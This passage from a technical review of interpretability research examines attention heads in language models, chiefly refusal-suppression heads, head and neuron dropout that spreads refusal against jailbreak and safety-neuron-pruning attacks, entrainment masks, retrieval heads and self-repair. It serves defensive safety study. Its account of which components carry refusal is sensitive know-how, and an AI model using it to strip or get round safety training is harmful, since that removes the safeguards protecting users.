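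They used this to build a detector that needs no training of its own. It finds where in the model activations differ most between harmful and harmless requests, and combines the strongest signals into one score. It reads more components than the heads in the attack analysis and needs only one run of the model.

The table gives average F1 scores over ten test sets. F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

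| Model | Its own refusals | Detector reading its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |

WildGuard, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, scored 0.880 on the same tests. Refusal in these models may therefore depend on a few vulnerable heads even though the information needed to refuse is more widespread. A detector like this could also trigger an adaptive intervention.

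### Heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied why some of these models answer harmful requests even when they seem to recognise the harm while reasoning. They trained a probe on the last layer to predict whether the model would refuse, and it was more than 95% accurate on validation examples. They then applied the probe at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

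In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same value as in well-aligned models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, a fixed template that closes the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and led to more refusals.

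Since the closing template is the same for every request, the drop must depend on information from earlier tokens, and attention heads are what carry such information forward. To find the heads responsible, the researchers took each head's output at the cliff position $T$ and applied the probe to it alone:

$$s_{l,h} = w^\top o_T^{l,h} + b$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and bias. A low score means the head directly suppresses refusal. Only a small fraction of heads, mostly in deeper layers, had a strongly negative effect. The researchers call these refusal-suppression heads. Like direct logit attribution, the score measures only direct effects.

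They then scaled down these heads with a static gate, set to 0 in the main experiments. They also rescaled the output to keep its overall size stable, because the model's text could otherwise collapse.

Ablating 3% of heads brought the share of harmful outputs below 10%. In a separate test that measured only the probe's prediction, ablating 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score. The researchers didn't generate text with that many heads ablated, because this can make the output collapse. They report no random-head control, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement is specific to the chosen heads.

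Yin, Leong and colleagues list three drawbacks of ablation. Removing a head may damage other abilities, because its output can mix signals for several tasks. The rest of the model may partly compensate for the missing heads. Intervening inside a model also requires changing the software that runs it.

They didn't measure how ablating the heads affects responses to harmless requests. The heads that suppress refusal on harmful requests might also stop the model from refusing harmless ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A higher refusal rate could therefore mean that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones better, or that it refuses more requests of every kind. They also didn't report the ablated models' scores on general benchmarks.

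The researchers propose retraining as a more practical remedy. For each training example, they subtract the final refusal score from the score on the plateau before the cliff, then train on the examples with the largest drop. The table compares this with training on all 40,000 examples. The models are versions of Llama-8B and Qwen-7B that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and each cell gives the percentage for Llama, then Qwen.

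| Training | Harmful outputs, JailbreakBench | Harmful outputs, WildJailbreak | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 / 31.2 | 19.0 / 38.0 | 42.7 / 45.4 |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 40.7 / 42.9 |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 41.7 / 44.7 |

Training on 700 examples achieved most of the safety improvement and lowered accuracy by at most one point on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. But these benchmarks don't measure unnecessary refusals either.

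### Spreading refusal over more heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, tried to make refusal less dependent on any small group of heads. Their method, attention head dropout, switches heads off at random during safety training. Each head's output becomes

$$\tilde{o}^{l,h} = \frac{m_{l,h}}{1-\beta}\,o^{l,h}$$

where $m_{l,h}$ is 0 with probability $\beta$ and 1 otherwise. Dividing by $1-\beta$ keeps the average size of the output unchanged. With $\beta = 0.5$, about half the heads are off at each training step and the others count double.

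This should help because training then rewards the model for having several heads that can each produce a refusal. Suppose any one of $k$ heads is enough. The model then fails to refuse only if all $k$ are off, which happens with probability $0.5^k$, or 50% for one head and about 3% for five.

The training data included 256 harmful instructions, each paired with the model's own response, and harmless instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca, again with the model's own responses. Writing $L_{\text{harmful}}$ and $L_{\text{harmless}}$ for the usual next-token losses on the two sets, the model minimises

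$$0.2\,L_{\text{harmful}}(\beta=0.5) + 0.8\,L_{\text{harmless}}(\beta=0)$$

Dropout applies to every layer, but only on harmful instructions. All heads stay on for harmless ones to preserve the model's usual answers. The researchers found that lower dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.3 could lead to overfitting and a noticeable loss of general ability. After training, all heads are on for every input, so the finished model needs no mask or trigger.

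They tested four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters against automated jailbreak methods. The table shows the percentage of responses that a separate safety model classified as harmful, before and after training.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
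| Qwen | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen-2 | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

The models' harmful responses also increased much more slowly than before as Huang and colleagues masked more heads. They made a new list of heads for each prompt in this test, although some heads appeared on every list for Llama-2.

Masking many heads can also distort the measurement of refusal. With 200 heads masked, the original Qwen began 46% of its responses with "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by", compared with none when 50 were masked. Counting apologetic phrases as refusals could wrongly include these expressions of confusion.

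General ability changed little. MMLU scores fell by 0.8 to 1.2 points in three models and rose by 0.1 in Qwen-2. The largest drop on any of the seven benchmarks was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on school science questions. Huang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the small losses come from dropout or from the limited set of harmless training examples.

Dropout barely changed how often the models refused harmless questions designed to look harmful. The refusal rate rose from 79.1% to 81.1% in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three models. Llama-2's rate was already high, so unnecessary refusals remained a problem.

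The main comparison is with the original models, not with models that had the same extra training without dropout, so some of the protection could come from the additional safety examples. Repeating the training with $\beta = 0$ would separate the effect of those examples from the effect of dropout.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, come closer to this comparison with a similar method for feed-forward blocks. During training, they keep the 8,000 neurons most important for refusal switched off and randomly drop 15% of the others. They then test the full model under an attack that prunes neurons important for safety. These are the numbers of harmful responses to 313 prompts:

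| Model | Original | Ordinary safety training | Masking and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 248 | 175 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 252 | 203 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 18 |

Without the attack, the two kinds of training worked equally well in Qwen2.5-7B, which gave no harmful responses after either. Spreading refusal helped only when the attack removed part of the model. The ordinary training used its own published settings, so the masking may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is large in all four models. Training with masking didn't reduce general ability, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K's mathematics problems rose from 73.6% to 80.7%, compared with 78.0% after ordinary safety training.

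## Do the same heads matter on every input?

A fixed mask works only if the heads that mattered on the researcher's test prompts also matter on later ones. Researchers have checked this most closely for two kinds of copying: repeating an irrelevant word from the prompt and retrieving a fact from a long document. In both cases, a fairly stable set of heads does most of the copying. In retrieval, though, different heads from that set are active from one token to the next.

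### Repeating an irrelevant word

The correct continuation of "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" is Beijing, but the first sentence raises the probability of Tokyo. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this effect contextual entrainment. Any token already in the prompt becomes more likely to appear again. They found the effect in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, even when the only added context was a random word such as "Promotion". The word's probability could rise by a factor of 10 to 100, but it usually started so low that the word remained an unlikely answer. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

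The added sentence can also help. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but when a sentence about Russians speaking Russian came before the prompt, its top answers included "Spanish".

Niu and colleagues trained a separate mask for each of 15 relations, such as a country's capital or a fruit's colour, in Llama-3.1-8B. Each mask switched off between 30 and 110 of the 1,024 heads, and the one for capitals switched off 36. Adding a distracting sentence that mentioned another city raised that city's average rank among the possible next tokens from about 1,757th to about 38th. Applying the capitals mask lowered it to about 1,290th.

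Niu and colleagues found a different list of heads for each relation and concluded that the heads are specific to the relation. If so, a developer would need one mask per relation and a rule for choosing between them.

Two results from the same paper weaken this conclusion. First, repeating the search five times for capitals also produced different lists. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, was only 0.32 to 0.55 between runs. Different lists for different relations are therefore weak evidence that the relations use different heads. Second, the mask for capitals helped in all 14 other relations. It achieved 98% of the improvement from the relation's own mask for a country's largest city, and 24% for the tool used in a task. The average was about half, even though most of the other masks switched off more heads.

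### One shared mask or one per relation

In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied this question directly using 19 relations in four families: associations (France and Paris), attributes (banana and yellow), parts and wholes (wheel and car), and categories (sparrow and bird). Each distracting sentence was a true statement about something else, as in the Tokyo example.

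Let $M(x)$ be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the distracting one on prompt $x$. Let $x_{\text{clean}}$ be the question alone and $x_{\text{attack}}$ the question with the distracting sentence in front. If $M_S$ is the same difference with the heads in set $S$ switched off, the normalised recovery is

$$R_S = \frac{M_S(x_{\text{attack}})-M(x_{\text{attack}})}{M(x_{\text{clean}})-M(x_{\text{attack}})}$$

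Suppose Beijing leads Tokyo by 6 points on the bare question and by 2 after the sentence about Japan. A mask that raises the lead to 5 recovers 3 of the 4 lost points, so $R_S = 0.75$. A mask that raises it to 8 has $R_S = 1.5$, which means Beijing now leads by more than it did on the bare question. Zheng and Shi counted only the 1,722 of 2,280 cases where the model preferred the right answer on the bare question and the distracting sentence cut the lead by at least 0.5 points.

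They compared sets of 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 8% of the total. The last column of the table comes from a separate set of questions without distracting sentences and gives the percentage on which the right answer was among the model's top three tokens.

| Heads switched off | How they chose the heads | Recovery | Top-3 accuracy, no distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 82.90 |
| Shared | Search on a mix of all relations | 1.464 | 84.07 |
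| Relation-specific | Search on the tested relation only | 1.404 | 78.50 |
| Family | Search on a mix of relations from one family | 1.306 | 82.17 |
| Residual | Family ranking with the shared heads left out | 0.959 | not reported |
| Random | | −0.091 | not reported |

Overall, the shared set did about as well as the relation-specific sets. It was better for attributes and categories and slightly worse for associations and for parts and wholes. Masks still worked best on the relation they were trained on. Average recovery was 1.40 on that relation, 0.96 on others in the same family and 0.84 on relations from other families, so even a mask trained on an unrelated relation recovered most of the lost lead. The ordering was the same in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

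Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 shared heads appeared on at least one relation-specific list, but 19 random lists of 80 heads would include about 63 of them. The average overlap is better evidence. On average, a relation-specific list had about 33 heads in common with the shared list, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

The family score fell from 1.306 to 0.959 with the residual set, which leaves out the shared heads, so those heads account for part of the family masks' effect. But 0.959 is still almost full recovery, even with all the shared heads left on. The shared mask is therefore sufficient to suppress entrainment but not necessary, much like the overlapping groups of heads that Nam and colleagues described. Not just any set of heads will do, since a set of 80 that the relation-specific searches had rarely chosen recovered only 0.082.

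A recovery above 1 suggests that the masks do more than remove the distraction. Zheng and Shi tested this on 100 cases by replacing the shared heads' outputs at the last position with their outputs on the bare question, instead of zeroing them. This recovered 60.4% of the lost lead. Zeroing may have a larger effect partly because it also changes earlier positions, and partly because of a side effect that happens to favour the right answer.

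The side effects on ordinary questions are the strongest argument for the shared mask. The mask for capitals lowered top-3 accuracy to 72.25% overall, and from 85.6% to 41.7% on questions about which constellation a star belongs to. Zheng and Shi argue that this happens because a search on a single relation can't easily separate heads that copy the distraction from heads that help recall the answer. A search on many relations favours heads whose removal helps in all of them.

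The shared mask also lowered performance on a test where the model had to learn made-up pairings from examples in the prompt. The right answer was in the model's top ten 61.0% of the time, down from 66.9%, although the share of correct first choices didn't change. The mask didn't affect simple spelling correction or translation from examples.

Liu and Chu found a larger advantage for relation-specific masks in their work on repeated sentences. They measured entrainment as the rise in the context sentence's average log-probability per token, over six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters:

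| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy change, no context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | | 60.7% |
| Relation-specific | 0.05 | −6.8 points | 62.1% |
| Shared | 1.11 | −2.3 points | 64.5% |
| Random | 2.01 | −4.1 points | 58.8% |

The relation-specific masks nearly eliminated entrainment, while masking the shared heads only halved it. But masking the shared heads gave more accurate answers both with and without the distracting context. List size may explain why the shared heads suppressed less entrainment. Liu and Chu's shared lists contained 2% to 4% of a model's heads, or about 20 to 40 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Zheng and Shi's experiment, a shared list of 20 heads recovered 0.21 and one of 40 recovered 0.72. Relation-specific lists of the same sizes averaged at most 0.30 and 0.65.

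### Retrieval heads change from token to token

*DySCO* (2026) describes retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, as a universal set that makes up less than 5% of a model's heads. Researchers find this set by averaging each head's behaviour over many examples, which hides any variation from one token to the next.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, measured the variation. They hid a sentence of the form "The magic word is" followed by a random identifier in a long document, then asked the model for the magic word. At each step $t$ of the answer, they gave every head a copy-paste score of 0 or 1:

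$$S_{l,h}(t) = \mathbb{1}\left[\,i^*\in I_{\text{needle}}\ \text{ and }\ x_{i^*}=\hat y_t\,\right],\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i\,\alpha_{ti}^{l,h}$$

Here $i^*$ is the position the head attends to most, $x_{i^*}$ is the token at that position, $I_{\text{needle}}$ is the set of positions in the hidden sentence, and $\hat y_t$ is the token the model produces next. A head scores 1 only if it attends most to a token in the hidden sentence and the model then produces that same token.

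In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads scored 1 at some step, but only about 13 at any given step. The sets of heads active at consecutive steps had a Jaccard overlap of 0.28.

| Model | Heads | Active at some step | Active per step | Overlap with fixed top 20 | Active heads that are in the fixed top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 238 | 13.0 | 0.35 | at least 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 149 | 9.7 | 0.31 | at least 99% |
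| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 415 | 20.2 | 0.46 | at least 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 172 | 6.2 | 0.21 | at least 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 176 | 6.1 | 0.18 | at least 99% |

The last column, which is calculated from the paper's figures but doesn't appear in the paper, changes how to interpret them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap fell from 0.35 to 0.12 when Lin and colleagues extended the fixed list from 20 heads to 100. They conclude that the active heads lie largely outside even a broad fixed list, but Jaccard overlap also falls when a list contains inactive heads. If only 13 heads are active, their overlap with a list of 100 can't exceed 0.13, so an overlap of 0.12 means that nearly all the active heads are on the list. Most of the 238 heads must therefore be active very rarely. The heads that do the copying change at almost every token, but they come from a stable pool of about 100.

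### Masking the active heads

Lin and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on the heads active at a given step. For every token of the answer, they ran Llama-3.1-8B once, recorded which heads scored 1, discarded the token and ran the step again with those heads masked. For comparison, they masked either the top heads from the fixed ranking or random heads, matching the average number masked.

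Masking the active heads made retrieval fail for almost every combination of document length and position of the hidden sentence, while masking the fixed or random heads made it fail for only some. The pattern was similar on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several passages. There, a head counted as active if it gave a large enough share of its attention to the relevant facts, excluding attention to the start of the text and the most recent tokens.

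The adaptive mask had a large advantage in this test because the first run revealed which heads were about to copy the right token. A fixed list of 13 heads leaves most of the pool switched on. The experiment shows that a short fixed list can't reliably block retrieval. A fixed mask on the top 100 heads might, but it would probably damage many other abilities, just as masking 50 retrieval heads damaged mathematical performance in the multilingual test.

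Running every step twice takes a lot of computation, so a practical method would have to predict the active heads. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to do this from the model's final hidden state, and it reached F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.86 in the five models. The final state is available only after all the heads have run, which is too late to mask heads for the current token, but it also contained information about which heads would be active for the next few tokens. The strongest linear correlation between the state and the pattern of active heads was 0.97 for the current token, 0.93 one token later and 0.92 two tokens later. These figures are for the best-matching combination of heads, so predictions for individual heads would be less accurate.

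### Choosing passages with fixed or changing heads

Lin and colleagues also compared fixed and changing heads in a practical task using HotpotQA. The model starts with all the passages hidden and drafts part of an answer. If a separate rule detects that it needs more information, the system uses five heads to choose what to show it:

1. It averages the five heads' attention over the passages.
2. It finds the positions with the most attention and takes a window of text around them.
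3. It makes only those windows visible, and the model rewrites the sentence.

The adaptive version used the trained network to pick five new heads each time, while the fixed version always used the same five. Each cell below shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, followed by an F1 score that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Model | Adaptive heads | Fixed heads | New random heads each time | Fixed random heads | Passages always hidden |
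|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | **45.6 / 55.9** | 39.8 / 51.0 | 27.2 / 36.7 | 27.2 / 37.6 | 25.2 / 32.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.4 / 49.9 | **42.8 / 53.9** | 22.4 / 31.4 | 22.6 / 30.5 | 18.4 / 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | **28.6 / 35.8** | 27.8 / 34.3 | 21.0 / 28.0 | 21.0 / 28.0 | 22.0 / 29.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | **28.4 / 38.4** | 27.8 / 37.9 | 27.6 / 37.6 | 27.2 / 37.5 | 19.2 / 27.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | **20.2 / 26.9** | 18.6 / 25.1 | 8.2 / 10.9 | 8.6 / 11.1 | 17.2 / 23.3 |

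Adaptive heads did clearly better than static heads in one model and clearly worse in another. In the other three, the difference was at most two points, which could be chance. Lin and colleagues suggest that in Llama-3.2-3B, which has the fewest heads of the five, each head may have to serve several functions. In Llama-2-13B, random heads did almost as well as either method.

The lead in Llama-3.1-8B also depended on using exactly five heads. With 10 heads, the F1 scores were 38.8 for adaptive heads, 37.7 for fixed heads and 38.1 for new random heads. With 20, they were 39.7, 38.1 and 37.1. So although the active heads change a lot from step to step, adapting to those changes brought only a small and inconsistent benefit.

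This experiment uses the heads to select which text the model may read, but leaves their outputs unchanged. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about whether an adaptive mask would control behaviour better than a fixed one.

### Heads that need only nearby text

Another way to ask whether a head's role is fixed is to restrict what it can read. Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, limited heads to a local window of 128 tokens, made up of the first 16 in the text and the most recent 112. The first few tokens are there because many heads direct attention to them regardless of content. For a given token $i$, a head counts as local if most of its attention falls inside the window $\mathcal{I}$:

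$$\sum_{j\in\mathcal{I}}\alpha_{ij}^{l,h}\ \ge\ \tau$$

With the threshold $\tau$ at 0.6, some heads in Llama-3-8B were local more than 95% of the time and others less than half the time. A third group switched between attending to nearby and distant text, depending on the token.

Donhauser and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which heads to restrict. A static criterion labels each head once, based on how often it is local, while an adaptive criterion applies the test above at every token. On tasks with long texts, they could restrict up to about 60% of heads with the static criterion and up to about 90% with the adaptive one without hurting performance. On a programming task with useful examples hidden in a long prompt, they could restrict over 95% of heads with the adaptive criterion, while performance with static methods deteriorated beyond 80%.

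The adaptive test has an obvious practical problem. It requires the head's attention to the whole text, which is the computation that a local window is supposed to avoid. Donhauser and colleagues therefore estimate the distant part. If the raw attention scores before the softmax roughly follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the total weight of $n$ distant tokens before normalisation is about

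$$n\,e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

The mean and variance come from stored statistics, so the estimate takes no more computation for a long text than for a short one. This version matched or beat the static criterion in most tests. The exception was Qwen2-7B on texts of 16,000 tokens, where the unrestricted model also scored very low. The researchers didn't demonstrate that this version saves running time.

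Restricting 85% of heads with the full adaptive test raised Qwen2-7B's average score on the 16,000-token tasks by more than 15 points, probably because the restriction hid irrelevant text. Static restriction produced no such gain. The number of heads that need distant text depends heavily on the question. When the prompt contained a long document but the question was unrelated to it, heads in almost every layer became local.

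Heads that read distant text also differ in how much of it they use. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) counted how many tokens it took to cover 90% of each retrieval head's attention. The number varied greatly between heads and grew with the length of the text, but the order of the heads from most to least concentrated stayed stable. The paper's method therefore keeps a fixed list of retrieval heads and adapts the number of tokens each one reads to the query.

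### Heads whose attention barely depends on the input

Some heads distribute their attention in much the same way whatever the text says. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, replaced such a head's attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ with their average $p_{ij}$ over a set of sample texts:

$$o_i^{l,h}=\sum_{j\le i}p_{ij}^{l,h}\,x_j^{l-1}\,W_V^{l,h}W_O^{l,h}$$

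The head then gives each position the same weight on every input, but its output still depends on the tokens at those positions. Li and colleagues chose the heads whose attention weights varied least between texts. These were mostly in the earlier layers and spread their attention widely. However, the measure favours heads with widely spread attention, because weights that are all small can't vary by much.

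They replaced a quarter of the heads halfway through training and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion. Replacing random heads instead nearly doubled the increase in the smaller model. The selection was also stable during training. Of the 36 heads that the method would have chosen a quarter of the way through, 30 or 31 were still selected at the halfway point.

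Replacing the same share of heads after training did much more harm. It raised the smaller model's perplexity by 8.2%, because the rest of the model had no chance to adapt. This is the relevant figure for anyone modifying a finished model. A smaller change may do little harm, since replacing 10% of the heads in Qwen3-4B without retraining lowered accuracy on five tasks by an average of only 0.37 points.

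Removing a head with a fixed attention pattern may still harm a model's performance. For the same number of training tokens, removing the selected heads raised perplexity more than fixing their patterns did. After the models had learned to recall eight pairs of items from a text, Li and colleagues tested them on 64 pairs. The model with fixed patterns got 54% right, while the ordinary model and two pruned ones got 26% to 29%.

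### Which behaviours have stable heads?

For every input, a fixed mask must include the relevant heads, and it should contain few heads that the model relies on for something else. The masked heads don't all have to be active on every input, because switching off an idle head usually does little harm, as with the head in Llama-2-7B that responds mainly to computer code.

Contextual entrainment comes closest to meeting both conditions. One list of heads works across very different relations, and it does less damage than lists made for a single relation. The evidence comes from short, templated prompts, so it is unclear whether the same list would work on long documents, where the model should copy some facts and ignore others.

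Retrieval meets only the first condition. About 100 heads do nearly all the copying, but the model uses these heads for many tasks. Blocking the retrieval of one unwanted passage would therefore require an intervention that depends on the token or on which text the heads may read. Some heads consistently read nearby text while others do so only some of the time, so a static restriction is partly effective and an adaptive one is more effective.

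Sycophancy looks less stable than any of these, because its two forms involve largely different heads. A developer would need to detect which kind of pushback the user is giving.

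## How does a model compensate when heads are removed?

Even masking the right heads can have less effect than expected, because later heads and layers receive a different input and change their output. When this change restores part of what the mask removed, researchers call it self-repair. Self-repair makes a head look less important than it is. Ablation can also disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the head's function, which makes the head look too important.

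### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the first known example of this compensation in GPT-2 small. They studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When the researchers switched these off, other heads that normally contribute little, which they called backup name movers, began copying the name. Two more heads, the negative name movers, make whichever name they attend to a less likely output.

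Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured the right name's lead over the other name. Removing all three name movers lowered the lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their original outputs so they couldn't respond. This lowered the lead by a further 0.57. Holding eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread. The backup heads therefore do some of the repair, but other components must contribute too.

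The term "backup" describes what these heads do on this kind of sentence, but according to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, some of them also copy names in ordinary text when no heads have been removed.

### Two heads that each look unimportant

Self-repair can produce the pattern described earlier, in which either of two heads is enough for a behaviour. Suppose the rest of a model favours a wrong answer by 2 points. Head A adds 4 points to the right answer. Head B, in a later layer, adds 1 point when A is on and 4 when A is off.

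| Heads left on | Rest of the model | Head A | Head B | Right answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B only | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| A only | −2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Removing head A or head B alone lowers the score by 1 point, and the model still answers correctly. Removing both lowers it by 5 points, and the model answers wrongly. A test that removes one head at a time would rank a third head, which adds 1.5 points and has no backup, above both A and B. Kadem and Zheng trace this problem to the assumption in common importance tests that removing a component has the same effect whatever else is present. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

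*Explorations of Self-Repair* measures self-repair as the change in the right token's score minus the change in the head's own direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Applied to the lead in the example, removing A gives $-1-(-4)=3$, so the model recovers 3 of the 4 lost points.

The paper applied this measure to Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of ordinary text, and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it more than made up for the lost contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's score.

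### Less opposition from later layers

A model can also compensate by suppressing an answer less. Suppose an early head adds 10 points to an answer's score and a later component subtracts 7 in response. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by only 3 points.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found two kinds of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In their detailed examples, a single later attention layer increased its contribution (the backup effect), while most others hardly changed. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, lowered it less. When a middle layer was removed, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost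 score. When an earlier layer was removed, more of the compensation came from attention. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from the feed-forward blocks.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout during training. But the Chinchilla model, which DeepMind trained without dropout, also compensates for removed heads, so dropout can't be the only cause. Training with dropout may still encourage redundancy, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues relied on this when they used head dropout to spread refusal over more heads.

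In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed to the two negative heads, which suppress the right name less when there is less of it to suppress. Single feed-forward neurons can have a similar effect. For one head in Llama-7B, *Explorations of Self-Repair* reports that the most responsive neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct contribution on over 40% of the tokens where that contribution was largest. But the responsible neurons varied with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

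Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is how self-repair works in general. In their view, nothing switches on after an ablation. Later components already respond in proportion to the removed signal, and the ablation makes that response visible. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for no signal and −1 for a reversed one, a later component $r$ contributes

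$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the component contributes more as the signal weakens. Head B in the example would follow $4-3\lambda$, so it would contribute 2.5 points at half strength. A true emergency backup would stay at 1 point until A had nearly failed.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false judgements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They identified one or two neurons per model that carried more than half of the judgement, then varied their signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope of response against signal strength, and 52 of the slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of the response range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

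The results from the larger models cover only one task and components chosen because they promote or suppress words like "true" and "false", so the share with negative slopes may not be typical. If the rule holds more widely, a gentler gate won't avoid compensation, because halving A's output would remove 2 points and B would add 1.5 in response.

Whole layers show a related pattern. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added. In Llama-3.1-8B, doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution often made the next layer push in the missing direction instead, most strongly early in the model. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked the pattern, so it can't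 explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this correction may be one reason steering often needs a very strong push.

### Rescaling by normalisation

Some of the repair involves no head or neuron at all, because normalisation enlarges the rest of the residual stream when removing a head has shrunk it. Let $S$ be the factor, proportional to the stream's size, by which the model divides the stream before converting it into scores, and let $S'$ be the factor after removal. If the head's output goes straight to this last step, *Explorations of Self-Repair* gives the change in the right token's score as

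$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.30 and the missing head subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.05, the score rises by about 0.23, even though the removed head had been raising it. The paper reports such rises after zero ablation. They don't mean the model has become more accurate, because rescaling also enlarges the gaps between all the other scores.

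Estimates of how much rescaling contributes to the compensation differ widely. *Explorations of Self-Repair* found that rescaling restored, on average, roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on the tokens where that head contributed most. Ahmad and colleagues estimated that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation factors at their original values, the backup heads in GPT-2 small still gained about 80% as much importance as they did without that constraint. The type of intervention may explain part of the difference. Ahmad and colleagues swapped a signal for its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas removing a head usually does.

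### When other heads take over but the answer still fails

The retrieval study by Lin and colleagues shows that compensation can be extensive and still fail. In a 5,000-token version of their hidden-identifier test, they masked increasing numbers of the heads that were copying at each step in Llama-3.1-8B, then counted how many of the model's 20 usual retrieval heads had newly started copying.

When five or more heads were masked, an average of 4.5 to 7 of the usual heads compensated. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 with no heads masked to 0.0 with 20 masked.

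Both measures exaggerate the contrast. The count of replacement heads comes from the best single step in each answer, while an answer counts as correct only if the whole identifier is right. If an identifier were 20 tokens long and the model got each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce only about 1% of identifiers in full. Replacement heads could therefore still copy many of the tokens correctly even when accuracy is zero.

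### When the measured effect is damage

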